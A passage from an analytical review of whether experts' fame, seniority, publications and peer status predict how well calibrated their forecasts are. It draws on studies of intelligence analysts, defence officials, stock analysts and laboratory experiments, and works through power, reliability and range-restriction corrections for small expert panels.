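Marquette Law School quotes Tetlock's conclusion that it made "virtually no difference" whether the experts had doctorates, policy experience or access to classified information, whether they were economists, political scientists, journalists or historians, or how many years of experience they had. The experts made so many predictions that luck on a few questions is a much less likely explanation for this result than it was for the small panels' results. But the conclusion is about forecasting performance in general and does not separate calibration from the ability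 to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Tetlock makes a weaker claim about publications. In *Everybody's an Expert*, a review of Tetlock's book, Menand quotes him as seeing no reason to suppose that contributors to top journals read new situations better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers. By this account, he found no evidence of an advantage, but he didn't report a measured correlation between publications and calibration.

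The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that the questions were unusually hard and controversial. If nobody could have foreseen the answers, experienced experts had no chance to show that they knew more. They could still have shown better calibration, because long experience might have taught them to recognise such questions and give, for example, each of three equally unpredictable outcomes a probability of about 33%. The objection therefore does more to weaken the evidence that experience doesn't improve knowledge than the evidence that it doesn't improve calibration.

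Tetlock found that fame was the exception, because "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. He also reported, in a passage that Stafforini reproduces, that "balanced" thinkers, who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28).

If thinking style were the only connection between fame and overconfidence, the correlation between them would be the product of these two figures, or about 0.10. It could be higher if fame also makes people more confident, or if journalists seek out confident people whatever their thinking style. Tetlock believes that causation runs both ways, with confident experts being more quotable and keener on attention. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he said that an expert who wants media attention should not be diffident.

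Tetlock's result is a good reason not to choose experts because they appear on television, but it doesn't show that experts whom other specialists respect are overconfident. Media fame differs from status among peers, since a television producer may want a clear and dramatic prediction, while a colleague who recommends someone for a panel may value caution.

### Senior and junior intelligence analysts

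The clearest case of seniority helping comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a government unit's reports on the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. The unit's 15 analysts had given the forecasts numerical probabilities in internal versions of the reports. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two outside specialists determined what had happened.

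Analysts usually counted as senior after more than four years in the unit's parent secretariat, though similar earlier work or long experience in the region could also qualify them. Seven of the 15 analysts were senior, including two who had started the period as juniors. The senior analysts wrote 68% of the forecasts.

Mandel and Barnes measured discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Their measure is the chance that analysts gave a randomly chosen event that happened a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. It was 0.951 for senior analysts and 0.909 for junior analysts, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025).

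This is a useful advantage, but the p-value overstates how certain it is. The test treated the forecasts as independent, although they came from only 15 people, and one or two unusually good or bad analysts could have produced much of the gap. The test also didn't adjust for the difficulty of the forecasts. Discrimination was 0.966 for easier forecasts and 0.913 for harder ones, so the seniors would have had an advantage if they had written more of the easy ones. To explain the whole gap, though, their share of easy forecasts would have had to be roughly 80 percentage points higher than the juniors', which is unlikely.

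Policy Options, in a plain-language account of the study, interprets the result as evidence that experience improves forecasting. That may be true, but the better analysts may also have been more likely to stay in the job. The distinction matters more to someone planning a career or a training programme than to someone choosing a panel, who only needs to know that the senior analysts were better.

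Mandel and Barnes found no effect of seniority on calibration. They modelled the outcome of each event on the stated probability, the analyst's seniority, the difficulty of the forecast and other characteristics, and tested whether a given probability meant something different for different kinds of forecast. Its meaning varied with difficulty but not with seniority, so a reader who saw "75%" in a report had no clear reason to interpret it differently depending on who had written it.

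Both groups were slightly underconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.074, made up of 0.016 for calibration and 0.058 for refinement, in Foster and Hart's terms. Always stating the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.240. Mandel and Barnes removed most of the miscalibration by making the probabilities more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

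If the seniors knew more than the juniors but had stated the same probabilities, they would have been more underconfident. They weren't clearly more underconfident, which suggests that their confidence had grown roughly in line with their knowledge. For seniority to make calibration worse, their confidence would have had to grow faster than their knowledge.

However, the unit's procedures may have hidden differences between individual analysts. Managers reviewed each forecast, and analysts normally consulted other experts and officials while drafting. A manager who corrected an overconfident junior would have improved the junior's recorded calibration. The study is therefore better evidence about the forecasts senior and junior analysts produce with review and consultation than about the intervals they would give alone, as they often have to in the first round of an expert elicitation.

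The same researchers obtained similar results in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which examined 3,622 forecasts. They could translate the wording of 2,013 of these into numbers, and found very good calibration and discrimination, again with some underconfidence. They found no evidence that the forecasts did well mainly because the subjects were easy.

### National security officials answering alone

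A much larger study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), found the opposite bias among people in related jobs. It surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges between 2015 and 2023. Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The answers come from a test, not from the officials' work, but they show how people in such careers judge uncertainty without help.

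When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time.

Almost anyone looks overconfident on hard questions, so comparisons with other people are more informative than these figures alone. The table shows how often statements were true, or events happened, when members of three groups gave them an 80% or 95% chance.

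| Group | 80% stated | 95% stated |
|---|---|---|
| National security officials | 55% | 62% |
| Online workers | 55% | 55% |
| Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project | 75% | 85% |

The 775 online workers took the same survey as one group of officials, and Friedman describes the two groups as roughly equally overconfident. The volunteers were in a geopolitical forecasting tournament and answered different questions, which may partly explain their better figures. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that tournament forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points.

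Friedman found no significant difference in overconfidence between men and women or between military and civilian officials. Americans were more overconfident than others by about a fifth of a standard deviation, perhaps because the survey was in English and they engaged with it more readily. He reports no comparison by rank or length of service, and the sample contains few junior people because officers normally have to study at such colleges to become colonels. The study shows that officials who had advanced this far were about as overconfident as online workers, but it doesn't show whether generals are better calibrated than captains.

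Friedman also gave a randomly chosen group a short text before the survey, with evidence that earlier participants had been overconfident and an explanation that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. They spent about two minutes on it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. The officials who read the text still did worse on average than if they had always answered 50%.

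The Canadian analysts and Friedman's officials had similar careers but opposite biases. The analysts wrote about regions they knew, decided which forecasts to include, and had to defend them to their managers. The officials worked alone, answering a long list of questions written by other people in one sitting. Mandel and Barnes suggest that being accountable to sceptical readers made the analysts cautious. If so, professionals who are well calibrated at work may no longer be well calibrated when they join a panel and answer unfamiliar questions alone.

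### Stock-market analysts

Stock-market analysts predict how much profit per share a company will announce each quarter. They give a single number without an interval, so nobody can calculate their hit rates. But they make enough forecasts for researchers to separate bias, a consistent error in one direction, from the rest of their error.

Ban and Mansour (2018), in *Are All Experts Equally Good?*, adjusted and weighted analysts' forecasts for large American companies from 2010 to 2016. For the companies in the S&P 500 index, they had about 434,000 forecasts by 5,711 analysts. They first corrected each analyst's bias for each company. If an analyst's earlier forecasts for one company had been too low by 3, 5, 2 and 6 cents, they added the average shortfall, 4 cents, to her next forecast. They then gave more weight to analysts whose past accuracy, experience, employer and other characteristics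 suggested they would make smaller errors.

The table shows the median reduction in error compared with a simple average of the analysts' forecasts. The second index, the NASDAQ-100, contains mostly technology companies.

| Information used | S&P 500 | NASDAQ-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20.9% | 27.7% |
| Bias correction without weights | 14.7% | 22.2% |
| Weights without bias correction | 2.6% | 5.2% |
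| Everything except past accuracy | 17.9% | 26.2% |
| Everything except experience with the company | 20.5% | 27.4% |
| Everything except the size of the employer | 20.9% | 27.9% |

The analysts' forecasts differed much more in bias than in precision. Part of the small gain from the weights came from favouring recent forecasts, which had more information behind them, rather than from identifying better analysts. Ban and Mansour conclude that the analysts differed modestly in expertise.

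Experience and employer size added almost nothing once the method used the other measures. Experience was measured only by how many times the analyst had already forecast that company's profits, not by years in the profession, and employer size only by whether the employer was in the top tenth by number of analysts. If experienced analysts had smaller past errors, past accuracy would already capture part of their advantage.

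Ban and Mansour liken bias to poor calibration because both are easy to detect and correct from a record of past forecasts. In a panel, an analyst who always guesses 4 cents too low would probably get a poor calibration score however much she knew about the company. An organiser with her record could correct this by adding 4 cents to each forecast, but couldn't work out whether to add or subtract just from knowing that she worked for a large bank.

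### When experience can teach calibration

Weather forecasters are the usual example of professionals whose probabilities can be trusted. Mandel and Barnes describe them and bridge players as very well calibrated. Both groups get quick feedback on many similar judgements. *Expertise of political and military leaders* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's more general condition that professionals can develop reliable intuition only if they get good, fast feedback and enough practice.

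The amount of practice matters because nobody can judge a probability from one outcome. Suppose events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen only 55% of the time. She would need about 40 such forecasts to distinguish the shortfall from chance. A weather forecaster who says 70% one day in ten would make that many in just over a year. A political analyst who says it twice a year would need 20 years, during which the world and her methods would change.

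The feedback also has to be clear. Even in the Canadian intelligence reports, the specialists could not definitely determine the outcome of about 20% of the forecasts with numerical probabilities. An expert who grades herself can count such cases as successes. Friedman cites Tetlock's finding that experts take full credit for forecasts that look wise in hindsight and explain away their failures.

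Many professionals also act on their own forecasts, which makes it hard to tell whether the forecasts were right. A doctor who thinks a patient has an 80% chance of getting worse will treat the patient. If the patient recovers, the treatment may have worked or the forecast may have been wrong, and the doctor has little reason to find out which. Mandel and Barnes argue that clients of doctors and lawyers care more about what is done for them than about how accurately the outcome was predicted. Intelligence analysts and weather forecasters, by contrast, can't do much to change the events they predict.

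Stock-market analysts keep their individual biases even though they get exact results every quarter for each company they follow. They may have reasons not to correct these biases. Researchers have suggested that analysts' conflicts of interest, and company managers' wish to avoid announcing disappointing profits, help explain why forecasts are usually too low. Quick feedback can teach people to be well calibrated only if they want their stated forecasts to be accurate.

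The Canadian analysts, by contrast, were fairly well calibrated, although Mandel and Barnes describe them as working without systematic feedback on their forecasts. Review by managers and colleagues may have partly made up for this. But without scores, the analysts had no easy way to discover that they were too cautious.

Even where feedback is good, years of experience may be a poor way to choose between professionals. A weather forecaster who gives a probability of 70% on one day in ten can discover a large error in those forecasts in her second year, so by her fifth year she may be as well calibrated as a colleague with 25 years' experience. Seniority would then distinguish beginners from everyone else but be of little use in choosing among the experienced people an organiser usually invites. Where feedback is poor, forecasters may learn no more about calibration in 25 years than in five.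 The number of forecasts someone has seen scored is therefore likely to be a better guide to her calibration than her years of work.

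## Experiments on why reputation and calibration come apart

A lack of feedback can explain why long experience often fails to improve calibration. It doesn't explain why greater knowledge, which most markers of reputation are supposed to reflect, often fails to improve calibration too. Laboratory experiments suggest some reasons. People who know more tend to give narrower confidence intervals, listeners prefer precise and confident advice, and confident people gain status in groups.

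### Knowledge narrows intervals as well as errors

An expert's smaller errors help her intervals contain the true value only if she doesn't narrow the intervals just as much. Suppose a novice's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10, and an expert's with a standard deviation of 5. An 80% interval has to extend 1.28 standard deviations either side of the best guess, which is 12.8 for the novice and 6.4 for the expert. If w is the distance the interval actually extends on each side and σ the standard deviation of the errors, the hit rate is

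2Φ(w/σ) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Only the ratio of w to σ matters.

| Person | Standard deviation of errors | Interval | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 | ±8 | 58% |
| Expert whose intervals shrink less than her errors | 5 | ±5 | 68% |
| Expert whose intervals shrink as much as her errors | 5 | ±4 | 58% |
| Expert whose intervals shrink more than her errors | 5 | ±3 | 45% |

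All three experts are twice as accurate as the novice, but one is better calibrated, one is the same and one is worse.

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) tested which of these patterns people follow. They gave 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals the same 40 questions. Half were about the university, such as what percentage of its students came from San Diego, and half were about the IT industry, such as Apple's share of the operating system market. Each group therefore knew more about one half of the test than the other.

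This design accounts for the professionals being older and more often men. Age or gender might widen someone's intervals, but should do so on both halves of the test. An effect of knowledge would make each group do better on its own subject.

All participants gave 90% intervals and were told to expect about four misses in 40 questions, but their intervals missed the correct answer more than half the time. "Experts" in the table means whichever group knew the subject better.

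| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on questions about percentages | 44% | 41% |
| Hit rate on questions about quantities | 43% | 36% |
| Hit rate that other students predicted for the percentage questions | 75% | 48% |

On the percentage questions, the experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth than the novices' but were also narrower, so they contained the truth only 3 percentage points more often. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 6 or 7 points in the experts' favour, so the experts were probably no worse calibrated than the novices. If the errors were roughly normal, both groups' intervals would have had to be about three times as wide to contain the truth 90% of the time.

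On the questions about quantities, the experts had smaller errors but their intervals were no narrower than the students', so their intervals contained the true value more often. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled with the size of the IT figures, which averaged over 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university figures. They expect that hit rates will usually be similar.

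The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which 136 other students looked at the percentage questions and predicted how the two groups had done. They correctly expected experts to give narrower intervals that were closer to the truth. But they also wrongly expected experts to be far better calibrated than novices, which is the social expectation hypothesis applied to intervals.

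Earlier studies had mixed results. McKenzie and colleagues describe one in which professionals tended to predict exchange rates better than well-informed amateurs, although both groups' 90% intervals contained the true rate only 40–56% of the time. The professionals' intervals were no narrower than the amateurs'. In another study, graduate students of finance were more overconfident about share prices than undergraduates.

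*Overconfidence over the lifespan* says that some forms of experience raise confidence without raising accuracy. Someone with that kind of experience would give narrower intervals, but her errors would stay the same size. If her errors had a standard deviation of 10 and she narrowed her intervals from ±8 to ±6, the share containing the true value would fall from 58% to 45%.

Self-ratings may have a similar problem. In *The Curse of Expertise*, better-educated people accurately judged how well they could explain topics that were merely familiar to them, but not topics from the subject they had studied at college. Explaining a topic is different from putting an interval around a number, but the result is a reason to be cautious about experts' ratings of themselves in their own specialty.

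### Questions with two possible answers

Knowledge has a different effect when people choose between two answers. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) is a review that includes Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's own experiments. The typical question is whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. Participants choose an answer and say how likely it is to be right, from 50% to 100%.

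In one experiment, people judged whether a European or an American had written each of ten handwriting samples. One group had first studied ten other samples labelled with the writer's origin, and another had studied ten without labels. The first group got 71% right and the second 51%, about what guessing would produce. Studying the labelled samples also made the first group much better calibrated.

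Calibration doesn't keep improving as people know more. Across 16 experiments or parts of experiments, average confidence correlated at 0.91 with the percentage of correct answers. But the percentage correct ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Confidence rose too slowly with knowledge, so people were overconfident when they knew little and underconfident when they knew a lot.

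Some comparisons in this research sort people by their test scores, which exaggerates the pattern. Someone who guesses luckily scores higher without becoming more confident, so she looks underconfident. The handwriting experiment avoids this problem because it compared people by what they had studied rather than by how they scored.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested whether expertise improves calibration apart from increasing the number of correct answers. They gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% of each set right and were no better calibrated on psychology than on general knowledge. In another comparison, graduate students were only slightly better calibrated than undergraduates on question sets that the two groups had found equally difficult.

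Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, reached a similar conclusion with experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident than non-experts, but the John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* reports that this could be because they got more answers right. When they were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts. Their confidence was also about as poor as non-experts' at separating right answers from wrong ones.

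The form of the question probably explains why knowledge improved calibration here but not on McKenzie's percentage questions. When a question has two possible answers, someone who learns more gets more answers right, which brings her accuracy closer to her confidence, which was too high to begin with. When a question asks for an interval, she also chooses how wide to make it. An economist who learns more about inflation can keep her old range of 2% to 6% and be right more often, or she can narrow it to 3% to 4% and be wrong as often as before.

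### Listeners reward precision and confidence

Experts may prefer narrower ranges because they are more useful to the people they advise. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, which they studied by asking people to rank estimates by preference. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two estimates of a house's selling price, $480,000–$520,000 and $200,000–$800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the second range contains the price, but many people would still consider the first a better estimate.

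These people's preference is reasonable, because the first range misses by only $5,000 and tells a buyer much more about what to bid, but they are rewarding the adviser for something other than calibration. A listener also knows how narrow a range is as soon as she hears it, but may have to wait years to learn whether it contained the truth.

Yaniv and Foster (1997) argued that researchers should judge interval estimates partly as communication, in which people trade some accuracy for informativeness. Mandelkern and a co-author use the same trade-off to explain why people seem much more overconfident when they give intervals than when they express their uncertainty in other ways. On this view, some of the overconfidence in expert panels comes from people trying to be helpful, but an organiser still can't assume that their 80% intervals will contain the true value 80% of the time.

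Price and Stone (2004) tested the preference for confidence directly in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the probability that each of 24 stocks would rise (Wake Forest University, 2001). One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought he knew more and, in the experiment that measured this, that he had more often been right about whether a stock would rise or fall.

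Suppose two advisers correctly predict the direction of the same seven stocks out of ten. The first always gives a stock a 70% or 30% chance of rising, so she is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. The second always says 95% or 5% and scores 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by saying 50% every time. Both are equally good at predicting which stocks will rise, but a client who takes confidence as a sign of knowledge will hire the second.

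*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more. It is sensible for listeners to look for variation in confidence, since someone who can tell likely events from unlikely ones won't be equally sure about all of them.

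Price and Stone found signs that people who enjoy hard thinking preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly, so it isn't safe to assume that scientists who rate each other are reflective enough to resist a show of confidence.

### Confidence, status and being found out

Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, studied social status rather than the choice of an adviser. In three of their six studies, overconfidence led to higher status, both in groups that met briefly and in longer-lasting ones. Some of the studies were experiments, and others observed existing differences between people.

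The finding about status bears only indirectly on calibration, because overconfidence here means mistakenly believing that one is better than other people. An engineer who believes she is the best in her office when she is the fifth best is overconfident in this sense, but her 80% intervals could still contain the truth 80% of the time. People who overrate themselves may also give intervals that are too narrow, but the finding doesn't establish that they do.

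Another limitation of this work, as *When overconfidence is revealed to others* points out, is that other people were unlikely to discover participants' real ability. Status earned by unjustified confidence might not last in a profession where colleagues eventually see who was right.

In the experiments with markets for advice in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, advisers were overconfident, and this helped them sell advice. Competition with other advisers made them even more overconfident.

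*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a Crossing Wall Street blog post, describes an experiment in which volunteers earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four advisers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not the weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became more precise over the rounds. This trend disappeared when each buyer had only one adviser and decided whether to pay for the advice.

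In the later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this, so advisers still gained nothing by being cautious. Buyers also learned the result of each of the eight rounds, which is much better feedback than most users of expert advice get. But strangers guessing weights from photographs have little else to judge an adviser by, while a scientist can read a colleague's papers.

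Advisers may deliberately express more confidence to an audience than people show when deciding in private, which Van Zant (2021) calls "strategic overconfidence". An expert who does this on television may still give honest intervals on an elicitation form she fills in alone. Her public statements would then be a poor guide to her calibration on a panel, though they could have earned her the reputation that got her invited.

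### Which explanation fits the field data

If experts gain status by knowing more, and they narrow their intervals in proportion as their errors shrink, high-status experts should be just as overconfident as everyone else. If people gain status by being overconfident, high-status experts should be worse calibrated. Listeners' preference for precise answers should make experts in general overconfident, but it should make high-status experts worse than others only if the same listeners decide who gains status.

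Most of the field data fit the first prediction better. McBride and colleagues found no consistent relation between ecologists' credentials and their performance, and seniority made no clear difference to the calibration of Canadian intelligence analysts. On the nuclear-risk panels, the experts whom colleagues cited most were, if anything, slightly better calibrated. In the reef nominations, the nominated novices looked slightly more overconfident than the nominated experts, which also counts against the second prediction, but that comparison was inconclusive.

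Tetlock's "experts in demand" are the clearest case of a negative relation between reputation and calibration. Journalists and their audiences hear an expert's confident prediction and rarely check it, like the students who compared financial advisers. In the Burgman workshops, by contrast, participants rated each other before the test, so overconfident answers could not have raised anyone's rating.

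Confidence may still affect scientists' status, even though their status shows no clear relation to their calibration. Some experts may have gained status partly by sounding sure, and others through careful work that also taught them how wrong they can be, and the two effects could cancel out. Status is also only weakly related to knowledge, which would hide much of any effect that knowledge has on calibration. The pooled correlation between status and accuracy in the workshops was 0.19. If knowledge correlated with status at that level and with calibration at −0.3, the resulting correlation between status and calibration would be only about −0.06.

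An experiment could separate these possibilities by having experts rate each other twice, once after reading each other's CVs and again after hearing each other answer questions aloud. The experts would also privately give intervals for the answers to other questions. If confidence earns status among specialists, the experts whose ratings rise most should be those whose intervals most often miss the correct answer.

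## What weak correlations from small panels can show

Most comparisons of experts' reputation with their performance have found no statistically significant relation. Writers often report such a result as if it showed that the relation is zero. In *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, Hanea and Nane (2019) say research shows that expert status is uncorrelated with the ability to give unbiased, error-free judgements. They cite only the Burgman workshops, where the pooled correlation between status and accuracy was 0.19.

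A study can also fail to find a relation because it tested too few people or asked them too few questions. The figures below are new calculations from standard formulas unless a source is cited.

### How often a small panel misses a real correlation

A study's power is the chance that it produces a statistically significant result when there is a real relation of a given size. With 20 experts, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.3, most samples of 20 will give values between −0.16 and 0.66, and only about a quarter will exceed 0.44, so the study's power is about 25%.

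To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, a study needs about

3 + (2.8/z)²

experts, where z is the Fisher transformation of the true correlation. For a correlation of 0.3, z is 0.31 and the answer is 85.

| True correlation | Chance that 20 experts give a significant result in the right direction | Experts needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 783 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 194 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 85 |
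| 0.5 | 62% | 29 |

The Burgman workshops had 13 to 25 people each and the nuclear-risk panels had four to eight. With eight people, even a correlation of 0.7 is not quite significant.

Several small studies together are more informative than one. If status and accuracy had correlated at 0.3 in all six Burgman workshops, the chance that none of the six first-round results was significant would have been 19%. With a correlation of 0.5, it would have been about 0.3%. The six null results are therefore weak evidence against a correlation of 0.3 but strong evidence against one of 0.5, which is roughly where Burgman and colleagues start to call a correlation strong.

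Small samples also exaggerate the correlations they detect. In a panel of 20, a correlation must be at least 0.44 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.2, any significant positive result will be more than double the true value. Someone who read only the significant results from such panels would think that reputation matters a great deal. They would make the opposite mistake if they counted the non-significant results as evidence that it doesn't matter at all.

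### Luck in short tests

Experts' scores are also noisy, because most panels answer few questions. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives ten 80% intervals, they will capture eight true values on average, but her hit rate has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/10), or about 0.13. Her intervals will capture six or fewer about 12% of the time. A colleague whose intervals capture the truth only 60% of the time in the long run will match or beat her on about 22% of such tests. These figures assume that the questions are unrelated.

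Yes-or-no forecasts need even longer tests. Hanea and Nane examined a version of Cooke's calibration score for experts who sort events into ten probability bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. They quote a rule of thumb that each bin should be expected to contain at least four events that happen and four that don't. The lowest bin, where about 5% of events should happen, therefore needs 80 questions, and all ten bins need nearly 300. Nobody in the geopolitical forecasts they analysed had answered more than 96 questions.

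One participant, who answered 13 questions, scored 0.94 on Cooke's measure and 0.21 on a new measure that Hanea and Nane proposed. Part of the gap is because the new measure compares only the total number of events that happened with the number the forecaster expected. Reputation could therefore correlate with one measure and not the other.

If luck explained all the differences between experts' scores, no marker could predict them. Cooke and colleagues tested this possibility in their review of 49 panels that had used the classical model. For each question, they randomly shuffled the panel's answers among its members, then scored the resulting imaginary experts, repeating this 1,000 times for each panel. If one real expert misses nearly every time, the shuffle spreads her misses across the panel, so nobody looks especially bad.

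If the experts had differed only by luck, the average calibration score of the real panel should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 cases. It did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone may explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. The differences in the rest seem real, but the test covers only one sitting, and an expert who misunderstood one part of her field could do badly throughout it and well on another subject.

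It is easier to tell that experts differ than to tell which one is best. In one of the 49 panels, 20 ice-sheet experts answered 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the performance weights for every set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and seven of those eight received no weight in some sets and all of it in others.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

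Noise in the scores pulls a correlation towards zero. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between people, with luck supplying the rest. If analysts know the reliability of both measures, they can estimate what the correlation would have been without noise:

r(true) = r(observed)/√(reliability of the marker × reliability of the score).

Suppose the accuracy scores in the workshops had a reliability of 0.4 and the peer ratings 0.9. Correcting the pooled correlation of 0.19 for this unreliability gives 0.19/√0.36, or about 0.32. The figure for peer ratings is plausible because each rating was an average over a dozen or more colleagues. The figure for accuracy scores is a guess, since Burgman and colleagues published no reliability for them. They ask how many questions it takes to validate one person's expertise, but don't give a number.

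Other studies give some idea of what the number might be. In the key-pressing experiment, an academic's errors on any two forecasts correlated at 0.09. The Spearman–Brown formula converts a correlation r between single questions into the reliability of a test with k questions:

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses the version of the Spearman-Brown formula for two halves of a sample, 2r/(1 + r). The academics' errors correlated at 0.09, so the general formula gives a reliability of 0.33 for five questions and 0.50 for ten. A reliability of 0.4 is therefore about right for the workshops if their participants resembled the academics. The non-experts' errors correlated at 0.29, which gives 0.67 for five questions and 0.80 for ten. Since the workshops included beginners, their scores could have been more reliable than 0.4. As reliability rises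 from 0.33 to 0.80, the corrected correlation falls from about 0.35 to 0.22.

Factual questions may generally be a poor way to measure individuals. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* reports that scores on a general knowledge test had poor reliability. The researchers replaced it with two reasoning tests, whose scores had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.76.

Published estimates of how reliably calibration can be measured don't agree on a figure. Jonsson and Allwood (2003) knew of only one earlier study that had measured, on two separate occasions, how realistic people's confidence was. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures of how well people's confidence tracks whether they are right. All had very high split-half reliability, meaning that two halves of the same test agreed, but most had poor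 test–retest reliability, meaning that people scored differently when tested again later.

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, found that single measures of overconfidence tend to correlate only modestly with one another, but that analysing many together reveals a trait that is stable over short and long periods. If they are right, a study that compares reputation with one short test of calibration is measuring a stable trait poorly. If a person's calibration instead changes a lot from month to month, no marker recorded in advance can predict the part that changes, and correcting the correlation for those changes would only estimate the result for a panel with steady calibration, which nobody can assemble.

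### When everyone tested is already an expert

Organisers selected the people in these studies before researchers tested them. The workshop participants had relevant technical training and experience, and members of the nuclear-risk panels had international reputations. DellaVigna and Pope drew their list of academics from participants in behavioural economics conferences. When a sample leaves out people of low status, the remaining differences in status are small compared with everything else that affects a score, so the correlation shrinks, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

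Let u be the spread (standard deviation) of status in the wider population divided by its spread in the sample. The standard correction is

r(wider) = ur/√(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

If the correlation in the sample is 0.2 and the standard deviation of status is twice as large in the wider population, correcting for the sample's narrower range gives a correlation of 0.4/√1.12, or about 0.38.

Whether to apply this correction depends on whom the organiser is choosing between. The uncorrected 0.2 is the relevant figure if she is choosing ten people from a list of 30 recognised specialists, but 0.38 may be closer if she would also consider junior staff and people from neighbouring fields. The Burgman workshops already included beginners and veterans, so their results probably need little correction for an organiser choosing among professionals.

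The formula also assumes a linear relation between status and performance, with the same scatter at every level of status. DellaVigna and Pope's data provide a partial check. Adding PhD students to the academics widens the range of status considerably, but the students' average error was almost the same as the academics'. On that task, at least, widening the range did not reveal a relation between status and performance.

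A panel made up only of experts can't show how members of the public would have done. The correction extends the line fitted to experts beyond the range of people tested, and the relationship may well be different there, because people seem to need some basic knowledge before they can judge how wrong they might be. A null result among epidemiologists is therefore no reason to think that a randomly chosen adult would do as well. To compare experts with the public, researchers have to test both groups, as Recchia and colleagues did during the pandemic.

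Selection can distort a correlation in another way, which the formula doesn't correct. Organisers usually have a specific reason to invite someone little known, such as having seen her do excellent work. Suppose status and knowledge are unrelated among all candidates, and an organiser invites the 20% with the highest total of the two. Among the invitees, status and knowledge will correlate at −0.64, because people with little of one needed a lot of the other to be invited. Real organisers can't judge knowledge this accurately, so the actual distortion must be much smaller, but it could hide a modest advantage for high-status people.

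### What a weak marker is worth

A marker that correlates at only 0.2 with skill can still be useful to someone who has many candidates and no other information about them. If the marker and the skill are both normally distributed, candidates in the top quarter on the marker average 1.27 standard deviations above its mean. Their average skill is 1.27r standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation between the marker and the skill.

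Suppose candidates' long-run hit rates for 80% intervals average 60%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. A test with ten unrelated questions would then have a reliability of about 0.4. The correlation between a noisy score and the thing it measures is the square root of the score's reliability, so the test scores would correlate with the long-run hit rates at about 0.63.

| How the organiser picks the top quarter | Correlation with skill | Gain in standard deviations | Average hit rate of those picked |
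|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Weak marker | 0.2 | 0.25 | 63% |
| Moderate marker | 0.3 | 0.38 | 65% |
| Strong marker | 0.5 | 0.64 | 68% |
| Ten-question test | 0.63 | 0.80 | 70% |

Even the noisy test performs better than a marker with a correlation of 0.5. But an organiser can check the marker in a few minutes by reading a CV, while a test takes time to write and requires the candidates' cooperation.

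The corrected figure of 0.32 is slightly too high for an organiser choosing people by peer rating, because it corrects for noise in both the accuracy scores and the ratings, and the organiser has only the noisy ratings to go on. Correcting only for noise in the scores gives 0.19/√0.4, or 0.30. If that estimate is right, picking the top quarter by peer rating would improve accuracy by about 0.38 standard deviations, roughly half the gain from a ten-question test.

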